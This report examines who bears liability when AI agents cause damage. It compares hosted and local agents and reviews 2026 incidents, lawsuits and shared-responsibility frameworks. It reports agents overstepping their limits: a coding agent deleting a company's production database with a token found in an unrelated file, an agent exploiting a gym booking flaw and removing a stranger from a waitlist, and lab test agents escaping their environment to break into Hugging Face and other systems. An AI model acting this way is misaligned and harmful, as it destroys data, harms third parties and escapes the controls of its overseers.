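# Who is responsible when an AI agent causes damage: hosted and locally run agents compared

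## What makes an agent hosted or local, and who is involved?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions with tools, beyond producing text. If someone asks about a late invoice, a chatbot drafts a reminder for a person to send, while an agent can look up the invoice, write to the customer and correct the entry in the accounts. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the process as a loop in which the model plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until the task is done or it needs an answer from a person.

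Some of those steps go wrong. An agent may delete data, enter a system without permission or place an order nobody wanted, and a person or company has to bear the cost. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects US courts to deny agents legal personhood, since software cannot pay damages or appear in court, and describes who is responsible for them in the United States as unsettled. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the parties that might be responsible are the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customized and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. Not every case involves all four, and what each could have prevented depends a good deal on where the agent runs.

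### The parts of an agent

Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. A division into five parts works better for questions of liability, because each part can have a different owner.

The model is the trained system that reads the situation and proposes the next step. A model provider trains it and supplies it either as an internet service or as open weights. Open weights are a file of the learned numbers that make up the model, which anyone may download and run. The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists its parts as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails. In an expenses agent, for instance, the harness might contain an instruction never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. An agent provider writes the harness and may also be the model provider. The operator is the person or business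 that starts the agent, grants its permissions and usually adjusts its settings.

The place of execution is the computer on which the agent's commands run. Credentials are the passwords, access tokens and signed-in sessions that let the agent into accounts, and they nearly always start with the operator. The target system is the database or website on which the agent acts. Its owner may be a stranger to everyone else involved but still has some control. For example, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warns users that websites can block automated browsers. Amazon's suit over Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that logged in to shoppers' Amazon accounts at their direction, concerns whether a site's refusal outweighs the user's permission. Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026 and lost it in August.

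The distinction between model and harness matters because a model by itself only returns text. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) describes how a request moves through the system. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools, and the model sends back text and tool instructions. The harness then determines whether to carry out those instructions, though the tool's access settings may still block the request. Burgess concludes that responsibility falls on whoever accepts a recommendation rather than whoever made it, and so ultimately on the agent's owner.

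That conclusion comes from Promise Theory, a way of modelling systems of independent parts, and no court has to follow it, but it gets the mechanics right. When a model proposes deleting a file, a piece of software between the proposal and the deletion could have required confirmation first. But it may be unclear who "the agent's owner" is, since one company may run both the model and the harness, or the harness may run on the user's own computer with settings the user chose. Anthropic's guide also gives a reason to doubt that blame will often fall on a single part, because a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment can each undermine a well-trained model.

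### Four arrangements

In a hosted agent, the model and the actions both run on a provider's computers. One example, as of December 2026, is the cloud browser in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work. It runs on a separate computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes their laptop. It does not use the cookies, saved passwords or existing sign-ins from the user's own browser. When a site requires a login, the user enters the details in a secure form, which passes them to the remote browser without showing them to the model. The session then stays open for later tasks until it expires. OpenAI designed the product to ask before it makes a payment or confirms a booking. By default it also asks before it visits a new website, but the user can switch that check off, which OpenAI advises against. The person operating a hosted agent therefore still makes decisions that matter, but on the provider's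 machine and within limits the provider has set.

A "local" agent is usually a split agent, which acts on the user's machine while its model runs on a provider's servers. In an ordinary local session, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, using the user's network and configuration. It needs the remote model for every step, however, and Anthropic's *Data usage* states that all prompts and model outputs travel over the network. The same is true of most uses of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers or servers and command through chat apps such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* states that sessions, memory files and settings remain on the user's host, while messages to a model from Anthropic or OpenAI go to that company.

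The model's provider still receives every request and so can filter it, but the agent may have access to the user's whole machine. An OpenClaw agent starts in a folder called its workspace, but it can open files elsewhere on the computer unless the user turns on sandboxing (confinement to a sealed-off area). A cloud session of Claude Code instead starts with a copy of the chosen code repository on an isolated virtual machine, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud*.

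Split agents also differ in where the harness runs. In a local session, Claude Code's harness runs on the user's computer. In the service described in OpenAI's *Architecture*, OpenAI runs the harness, and a business can connect its own laptop or server to execute commands. The business is then responsible for starting and stopping that machine and for preserving any files it needs, while each command is chosen in a loop that OpenAI runs.

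The third arrangement is an agent on a cloud the customer rents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one in March 2026 in *Introducing OpenClaw on Amazon Lightsail to run your autonomous private AI agents*. The customer rents a small server with OpenClaw already installed, and the agent by default uses models from Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for supplying models from several companies. The customer can change the server's permissions within AWS. AWS's *Host agent or tools with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* describes a more flexible version for businesses, in which the customer brings its own agent code, built on any framework and calling any model, and AWS runs each session in a separate small virtual machine. Running in the cloud is a poor guide to who provided an agent, because these agents run on remote machines as ChatGPT's cloud browser does, but AWS wrote neither agent's harness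 and the customer decides what each agent may do.

A fully local agent is the only kind whose model and actions both run on hardware the user controls. NVIDIA's *Run OpenClaw with a Local LLM*, updated in August 2026, explains how to set one up on NVIDIA hardware and recommends open-weight models such as Qwen3.6. No data leaves the machine unless the user adds an outside service. The guide advises using a dedicated computer and separate accounts for the agent, and warns that nobody can eliminate all the risk and that users proceed at their own risk. The harness, OpenClaw, has no seller, since it is looked after by a charitable foundation that is funded by donations and offers no paid product. There are also fewer outside checks, because local models lack the safety filters of hosted providers, as OpenClaw's *Local models* points out.

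An agent can easily move between these arrangements, sometimes without anyone noticing. The setup checklist in *Local models* includes keeping hosted models available as fallbacks, and OpenClaw can change models from one turn to the next when a provider returns an error, so a job that began fully local may finish as a split one. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* describes a command that lets users deliberately move a cloud session, with its conversation history, to their own terminal. After an accident, the product's name is often not enough to classify the agent, and one has to know where the model and the harmful command were running at the time.

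### The legal terms

Negligence is carelessness that harms someone the careless person had a duty to protect. According to LibreTexts' *Negligence*, a claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damages. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. Axios describes as a core dispute whether AI companies should be strictly liable for their agents or should pay only when they failed to take reasonable precautions.

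Product liability is the responsibility of those who make or sell a product for harm that its defects cause. Depending on the country and the kind of defect, it may be strict or may come close to negligence. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests how a claim against an agent might look: the design was defective because it required no human approval for high-stakes actions. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong that another committed, as an employer does for an employee at work. It fits software awkwardly, because the doctrine supposes a wrongdoer whom the law can recognize as one. (The law also has an older meaning for "agent", a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. Here the word means the software, except in the phrase "agency law".)

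An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. It moves money between the parties who agreed to it but does not by itself stop an injured outsider from suing either of them. When more than one person is liable for the same loss, their liability may be joint or several. Under joint liability, usually in the form called "joint and several", the claimant can collect the whole sum from any one of them, who may then pursue the others for their shares. Under several liability, each owes only their own share. If two companies are equally to blame for a $10,000 loss and one is bankrupt, the claimant can recover $10,000 from the other under joint liability but only $5,000 under several liability.

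Which of these doctrines applies depends first on who suffers the loss. An operator who loses its own data has normally accepted at least one provider's terms of service to get the agent, so the dispute starts with that contract. A third party is someone harmed by the agent who has no contract with its provider. English law makes the same distinction. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that the Ministry of Justice supports and a senior judge chairs, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement is guidance, not legislation. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports its position that existing contract or tort law will govern most cases (tort is the law of civil wrongs, including negligence). Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability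 for AI harms* adds that a contract will often determine who bears the risk between an AI provider and a user, and that without a contract, liability often depends on negligence.

Frankfurt Kurnit similarly says that in the United States, a contract between a business and its vendor does not bind consumers or regulators. Contracts can still affect who bears a third party's loss. The injured person may have a separate agreement with the operator, and an indemnity may shift the cost to another party after that person has been paid.

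### The deleted customer list

This report uses one invented case to compare the rules. A small business, the operator, tells an agent to tidy its customer list. The list is in a database that the operator controls, and the agent has a login that lets it delete data there. The agent also has the operator's login to a supplier's ordering system. The agent deletes the list, and rebuilding it and lost sales cost the operator $60,000. The agent then sends a wrong instruction to the supplier's system, which carries it out, costing the supplier $40,000.

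No outsider attacked the agent, and nobody intended either result. Both losses are financial, with no injury or physical damage. The supplier is a third party because its dealings with the operator include no term about errors of this kind, and it has no contract with any company behind the agent.

Two of the five parts are the same whether the agent is hosted or local. The operator supplied the credentials, and the target systems belonged to the operator and the supplier. Who provides or controls the other three parts depends on the arrangement.

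| Arrangement | Model | Harness | Computer that ran the commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted (ChatGPT Work's cloud browser) | Provider trained and ran it | Provider wrote and ran it; operator chose among its settings | Provider's |
| Split (Claude Code in a local session) | Provider trained and ran it | Provider wrote it; operator ran and configured it | Operator's |
| Rented cloud (OpenClaw on Amazon Lightsail) | Operator chose it; Amazon Bedrock supplied it | OpenClaw's developers wrote it; operator configured it | AWS owned it; operator administered it |
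| Fully local (OpenClaw with Qwen3.6) | Model provider published the weights; operator ran a copy | OpenClaw's developers wrote it; operator ran and configured it | Operator's |

With the hosted agent, the provider's model generated the instruction to delete, and the provider's harness sent it from the provider's computer, in a session the operator had signed in to. The operator controlled how the task was worded, what the login could access and whether a backup existed.

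With the split agent, the same kind of model made the same proposal, but the harness that let it through was running on the operator's computer under the operator's settings. In a terminal on the user's own machine, Claude Code can be set to ask for approval at each step or to skip approvals altogether. Anthropic's cloud sessions offer neither mode, so an operator who works locally can be more careful or more reckless than the hosted product allows.

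On the rented server, AWS controlled the physical machine and the supply of the model, and the operator controlled the settings and logins that made the deletion possible. In the fully local case, no provider could notice anything. The model provider's involvement ended when it published the weights, and OpenClaw's developers' involvement ended when they released the version that the operator installed. In all four cases, the supplier controlled its own system, including any check on unusual orders, and that system received an instruction under the operator's login.

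## What damage have agents done, and who bore it?

Two incidents from 2026 resemble the two halves of the customer-list example. In April a company's agent deleted the company's own database, and in August Australian media reported that a man's agent had pushed a stranger off a gym waitlist. Both incidents involved split agents. In a larger group of incidents, AI companies were testing their models when the models entered outsiders' systems. All the known lawsuits concern those tests.

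### PocketOS and its own data

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms and similar businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a separate copy of the system for testing) when it hit a mismatch between credentials. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and the deletion took nine seconds.

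The agent used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane wrote that nobody there knew it could also delete data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab adds that the token was on the user's machine and carried the widest access Railway offers. So the model ran on a remote server, the credential came from the operator's computer, and the damage occurred in the operator's account on a third company's cloud.

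The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had any record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the outage at 30 hours.

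On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a message reproduced by Tom's Hardware. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as hardware failure, Abdelwahab explains, but the way the agent deleted the volume had made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS and its customers bore the disruption, and Railway did the recovery work. Crane had contacted lawyers while the data was missing, but neither Crane nor Railway mentioned compensation or a lawsuit when announcing the recovery.

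Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules, but the command still went through. Railway's programming interface then carried out the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation. Crane put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility for the model. Railway answered that the request carried a valid token, so its system treated it like a request from any other program. But it conceded that its process for creating tokens did not make the choice of access level obvious, and that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion only if they made it from the dashboard. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to deletions made by programs.

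The two accounts conflict on whether Railway's customers can narrow a token's access, which would matter in a lawsuit. Crane wrote that they cannot limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one for a single project that the customer can restrict to one environment. If a narrower token would have been enough, PocketOS gave more access than it needed to. But none of the ordinary tokens on Railway's list is limited to certain kinds of operation, so a narrower one might still have allowed the deletion of anything within its scope.

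Crane also gave a good deal of weight to what the agent wrote when asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the rules it had broken and stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards from the conversation, not from a record of how the command came about. The command itself and the token's permissions are firmer evidence, and the two accounts agree on both.

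### A stranger on a gym waitlist

An Australian user, whom the press calls only Andrew, wanted a place in a popular gym class. According to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, his agent was OpenClaw running Claude, so the model ran on a remote server while Andrew controlled the harness. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent used a flaw in the gym's booking system to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit, then removed a stranger from a waitlist when Andrew asked it to move him up. The system didn't stop customers from cancelling each other's places, so the agent seems to have needed only Andrew's login.

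The stranger bore the loss of a place on a gym waitlist, at least at first. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), noted that Andrew, the agent's user, had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. There is no known claim, and the loss would probably be too small to justify one.

Responsibility is harder to assign here than for PocketOS, where the operator was also the victim. Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) stresses that Andrew never asked the agent to remove anyone, but he did ask to move up the waitlist, which could happen only if another customer ahead of him left it. If he already knew that the agent had got around the booking limit, that request looks less innocent. The booking system's owner had also left the flaw in place. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*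 (2026) describes both use and misuse of an AI system, which does not settle whose fault it was.

The details are also less certain than the headlines suggest. Much of the coverage retells a single report by Australia's ABC News, and the retellings differ. For example, the Australian cyber security organisation AUSCERT says in its *Week in review* (2026) that the agent booked weeks ahead, not months.

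### The AI companies' own tests

The largest incidents did not involve customers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, reportedly without the normal safety checks, according to ThreatCluster's *Alabama AG Subpoenas OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack Investigation* (2026). The agents got out of the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and suspected an AI agent. The following week OpenAI announced that two of its models were responsible, as NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports.

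According to the complaint that California later filed, as described in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and OpenAI, by its own account, learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

The agents started on OpenAI's computers and did their damage on other companies' systems. Fortune (2026) reports that they used other people's exposed logins to enter four accounts on four services. A customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, was among those affected, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

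Other companies have had similar incidents. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) wrote on 3 August that Anthropic's models had entered the live systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google have acknowledged similar attacks by their models, according to BBC reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

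California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. According to Stanciuc's summary of the complaint, some agents reached employee records at outside organizations, containing names, birth dates and addresses, and others gained administrator access to key OpenAI systems. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Bot Mutiny said most of the cases were low in severity, with little or no impact.

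Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, these demands were not a lawsuit, and OpenAI had agreed to neither at the time.

When a customer's agent causes damage, the customer can blame the model or the harness, and the provider can blame the customer's instructions or permissions. In these tests, the AI company chose the task, ran the agent and set its limits, so it was both provider and operator and had no customer to blame. But experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* think plaintiffs may be able to sue the breached company as well as the agent's maker, and that the defendants could then bring claims against one another. For example, Hugging Face might have to defend its security practices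 if its users lost anything.

### Lawsuits and inquiries

Three lawsuits followed between September and November 2026, and Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in any of them.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. LASST holds that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The suit is based on a California computer-crime law that applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes such access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

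The word "knowingly" is a difficulty for LASST because OpenAI says it did not find out until later. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST also relies on a California statute, in force since 1 January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but it must still prove the rest of its claim. OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit".

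California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. It also claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. As of 17 November, press reports mentioned no ruling and no response from OpenAI in court.

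Even if California wins, Hugging Face may receive nothing. The state is asking for an injunction, the surrender of gains, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The fines would go to public funds, and their total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but counting every misled user could produce a far larger sum.

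On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They seek a court order against the companies, not compensation (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The incidents they list include an attempt to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The case was at its earliest stage in mid-November.

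Government inquiries began before the lawsuits. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, Axios reports. These requests matter because OpenAI holds most of the evidence of what its agents did, but they are not accusations. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August under a law on deceptive trade practices, and California did so in September. According to California, OpenAI replied with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over digital security.

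Anthropic has told investors that the law is unsettled. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported the warning on 30 September, as the company prepared to go public. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic said that it could face large and unpredictable claims if its agents cause harm while acting for users, and that it was uncertain how far its contracts would protect it.

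A company selling shares has good reason to list every risk it can think of, since investors may sue over an omission. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page October filing. The warning is therefore not an admission of liability. Still, Anthropic is not sure that the terms of service it wrote will hold. The nonprofits also cite an amended filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

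### How the cases came to light

These cases became public because someone had a reason to talk about them. Crane wanted to warn other customers and invited reporters to get in touch. Andrew works at an AI company. The AI companies disclosed incidents from their own tests, although Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI explained it. An operator who loses some files and restores them from a backup has little reason to tell anyone.

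Nobody can tell from this sample how often agents cause damage, or whether hosted agents are safer than local ones. Claude was the model in both incidents outside the labs, but that may only reflect how many people use it for this kind of work. The totals for the labs are not much more reliable. California alleges more than 80 incidents at OpenAI, while the nonprofits refer to thousands of attacks and similar events under investigation at several companies. As plaintiffs, both have an interest in a high number, and they may be counting different things.

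None of the cases here involves a fully local agent, or a hosted agent working for an ordinary customer. Accidents with fully local agents are easy to miss, because no provider sees them and the operator may be the only person harmed.

A handful of cases can show only that certain failures are possible. A split agent destroyed data that its operator had never mentioned, and another apparently harmed a stranger while doing what its user asked. In both cases, an ordinary check in the target system could have prevented or undone the harm, whatever the agent did. Railway could have delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the gym's system could have let customers cancel only their own bookings. PocketOS got its data back because Railway had a copy, and no court or contract had to force anyone to pay.

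The pending lawsuits will not fill these gaps. A ruling against OpenAI would concern a company that trained the model, ran the agent and chose the task, so it would settle little for a small business that told another company's agent to tidy its customer list.

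## What do shared-responsibility models assign to provider and customer?

When businesses first moved their work onto rented computers, they were confused about who was responsible for what, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026). The cloud industry responded with the shared-responsibility model, a published table that divides security tasks between a cloud provider and its customer. Several organizations have now extended the idea to AI, and two of them published versions covering agents in 2026. Those two versions differ on who is responsible for what an agent does, and neither deals well with an agent on the user's own machine.

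### The cloud original

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS protects the infrastructure, from the buildings and hardware up to the software that divides one physical machine among many customers. The customer protects what it puts on that infrastructure. AWS calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. Both handle some tasks, but for different components. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure, while the customer patches the operating system and programs on the server it rents.

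The customer's share of responsibility depends on the service it buys. With software as a service, such as web-based email, the provider runs nearly everything. With platform as a service, the provider runs the machines and operating systems, and the customer brings its own application or data. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents little more than a virtual machine. On EC2, AWS's server-rental service, the customer has to handle updates, installed software and firewall settings. On S3, its storage service, AWS handles all of these, and the customer manages only its data, its encryption options and the permissions it grants.

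Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* adds the case of a company's own premises, where the customer owns the whole stack. Wherever the work runs, the customer remains responsible for its data, devices, accounts and access management. The customer is therefore responsible for a login with too many permissions, even with the most fully managed service. In the customer-list example, the operator would be responsible in all four arrangements for the login that let the agent delete the list.

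These tables assign responsibility for each component to whoever controls it. That works well for servers and firewalls, which usually behave as configured. It works less well when a model, a harness and a set of permissions combine to produce a single command. According to theCUBE Research, cloud computing divided responsibility by infrastructure layer, whereas agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers.

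### Microsoft's and AWS's versions for AI

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform runs the model and filters its inputs and outputs. The application connects the model to data, plugins and other software. Usage covers what people do with the result, including access controls and staff training. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for its security. The customer therefore has the most to do when it brings its own model to rented infrastructure, and the least when it uses a finished product such as Copilot. Microsoft recommends starting with finished products for this reason. Even with Copilot, Microsoft leaves user training entirely to the customer.

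According to its cloud page, Microsoft also holds customers accountable for mitigating prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Microsoft commits to providing platform-level safeguards, but a customer using a finished product can do little beyond limiting what the AI may read and do. Security Boulevard reports that other AI vendors have gone further and treated prompt injection and user error as "out of scope" of their security programs.

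AWS had published no AI version of its shared-responsibility model when the Coalition for Secure AI surveyed the field in May 2026. The closest equivalent is AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* from November 2025, which sorts agents into four scopes by how much they may do on their own. They range from an assistant that can search calendars but not book anything to a scheduler that identifies from meeting notes that people agreed to meet again, checks their calendars and sends the invitations unprompted. AWS recommends stricter controls at each successive scope in six areas, including identity, memory and logging. The matrix helps a business decide how closely to guard an agent, but it does not divide responsibility for those controls between AWS and the customer.

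AWS has divided responsibility between itself and its customers for at least one hosted agent, AWS Security Agent, which tests customers' systems for weaknesses. AWS counts the AI models and the testing agents as part of the infrastructure it protects. This commitment to protect the agent from attackers is narrower than taking responsibility for the agent's mistakes.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's five layers

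The most detailed attempt is the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the coalition's governing board approved on 26 May. The coalition is an industry project, and the framework's contributors and reviewers include people from Cisco, Meta, Google, Amazon and Anthropic. It divides an AI system into five layers:

- **Business and usage:** the organization's policies, training and compliance with the rules of its industry.
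- **Information:** the data the system uses and who may see it.
- **Application:** the product built around the model, including its tools and guardrails.
- **Platform:** the computers and services that run the model.
- **Model provider:** the training, testing and documentation of the model.

The coalition's main principle is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party. In the project-management vocabulary it uses, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for whether it gets done. Neither term means liable for damages.

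A matrix then applies the layers to four ways of buying AI. "Agent-PaaS" is a platform for building and running agents. These are the entries for the customer:

| Layer | Finished software | AI platform | Agent-PaaS | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | Customer-owned |
| Information | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
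| Application | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Platform | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Model provider | Not applicable | Model evaluation | Shared | Customer-owned |

All 20 of the provider's entries are "provider-managed", which fits poorly with the principle of one accountable party. According to the matrix's key, "provider-managed" means that the provider owns and operates the layer, while "customer-owned" means that the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls. In the infrastructure column, every layer has both labels. The label "shared" is almost as hard to reconcile with that principle.

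The coalition probably meant each row to describe only one party's part of the layer. Its appendix on infrastructure services supports this reading. In it, the provider supplies computing, storage and networking, and the customer handles the operating system, running the model, guardrails and monitoring. The appendix is a better starting point than the matrix for anyone using the framework.

The principle can also hold if the activities are defined narrowly enough. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026), an unofficial guide by a security consultant, considers an application that runs on one company's servers and calls a model on another's. Keeping the application running is one activity and keeping the model available is another, so each has one accountable company. This works for an outage, because it is usually possible to tell which service went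 down. But readers can easily classify the same product differently. Chuvala treats Claude on Amazon Bedrock as an infrastructure service, whereas the coalition lists Bedrock as an AI platform. His classification gives the customer a larger share of the responsibility.

### A prompt injection, and a deletion

The Coalition for Secure AI describes an example in which an attacker uses prompt injection to get past a customer-service chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot exposes personal data from a connected database. It holds four parties accountable. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for the isolation between customers that should limit the damage. The application developer is responsible for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away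 from the personal data. The organization that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and having a plan for incidents.

This division of responsibility shows each party what to fix, which is better than the model provider blaming the configuration, the cloud provider blaming its customer, and the developer blaming the model. It does not establish whom the people whose data leaked can claim from, or in what proportions. Two of the assignments are also nearly the same, since the developer builds the access controls and the organization decides what they should allow. If the chatbot could read a table it did not need, the developer and the organization could each reasonably say that the other should have prevented it.

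The PocketOS deletion is a harder case because it involved no attacker. Under the framework's detailed tables, the organization is accountable for identity and access management, which would cover the powerful token in PocketOS's files. The application developer is accountable for safety systems, which would cover the guardrails in Cursor that failed to stop the command. The model provider, here Anthropic, is accountable for the model's safety.

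Railway is hard to place in the framework. The coalition describes a platform provider as one that supplies infrastructure for AI models, but Railway hosted PocketOS's database, not its model. None of the eight roles covers the owner of a system that someone else's agent acts on. The framework would also leave out the gym's booking system and the supplier in the customer-list example. This is a serious gap, because missing checks in the target system were part of the cause in both real cases.

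The framework also may not be meant to cover accidents. It refers to system failures and harm in general, but the coalition limits its work to security and excludes safety and hallucinations. Anthropic (2026) pointed to a similar gap in a March submission to NIST, the US standards agency. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to delete last month's emails and a certain person's emails. The user means only messages that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes everything that fits either. The agent had permission and nobody attacked it, and Anthropic argues that existing NIST frameworks have no category for a failure in which nothing malfunctioned. The deleted customer list is a failure of this kind.

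### Accountability that moves with autonomy

For agents, the coalition adds a scale of autonomy adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars. At L0 the system only provides information, and at L1 a person starts each action. At L2 a person approves the agent's plan, and at L3 the agent acts within guardrails while a person watches. At L4 a person handles only exceptions, and at L5 people review the work afterwards.

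Accountability for the agent's behavior shifts along the same scale. At L0 and L1 it stays with the user or organization. At L2 and L3 it moves to the application developer, who must build the approval process or enforce the guardrails. At L4 and L5 the developer shares it with the agentic provider, which supplies the software and runtime on which the agent is built. The organization is still accountable for setting the agent's limits and deciding when a person should step in. At L5, the coalition also advises organizations to get accountability clauses in their contracts with agentic providers. Shared accountability at L4 and L5 conflicts with the rule of one accountable party, and the framework does not explain how to reconcile them.

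The idea has some merit. Someone who approves every step has many chances to catch a mistake, but if they only read a report the next morning, it is too late to catch one, and the design of the guardrails matters more. The group that proposed the rule also included AI companies, even though the rule puts more responsibility on the suppliers of agents.

But the operator often chooses the agent's level of autonomy, as with Claude Code's approval settings. An operator who switches approvals off moves the agent up the scale, which shifts some accountability to the companies that supplied the agent. Taken alone, that would reward carelessness. The coalition would presumably answer that the operator remains accountable for the limits it set, which is sensible but returns much of the burden to the operator.

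The shift also makes little difference when one company holds several of the roles. Anthropic is the model provider, the application developer and the agentic provider for Claude Code, so moving accountability from the developer to the agentic provider changes nothing. A business that builds its own agent is both the organization and the developer, so it keeps the accountability that, under the scale, leaves the user at L2. The scale matters most when an operator buys a finished agent from another company, as in the hosted version of the customer-list example.

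### One owner for everything

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* on 22 June 2026. Agent 3SRM builds on the group's existing catalogue of 247 control objectives for AI, which divides them among five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. It maps these assignments onto a ten-layer description of an agent and identifies responsibilities that the catalogue misses because it was designed for AI services in general.

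It then adds an "Agent Owner", who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for all of the agent's actions. Many agents now pass part of a task to other agents, and the model also defines chains of accountability for these cases. The owner would therefore remain accountable even if a sub-agent had issued the harmful command.

Both frameworks divide the security work among several companies, and at low levels of autonomy both would hold the user or organization accountable. They differ when the agent works largely alone. Suppose the agent that deleted the customer list was operating at L4. Under the coalition's framework, the developer and the agentic provider share accountability for the agent's behavior, and the operator is accountable for the limits it set. Under Agent 3SRM, one owner is accountable for both the deletion and the wrong instruction to the supplier, however independently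 the agent was working. Here, that owner would most naturally be the small business that started the agent.

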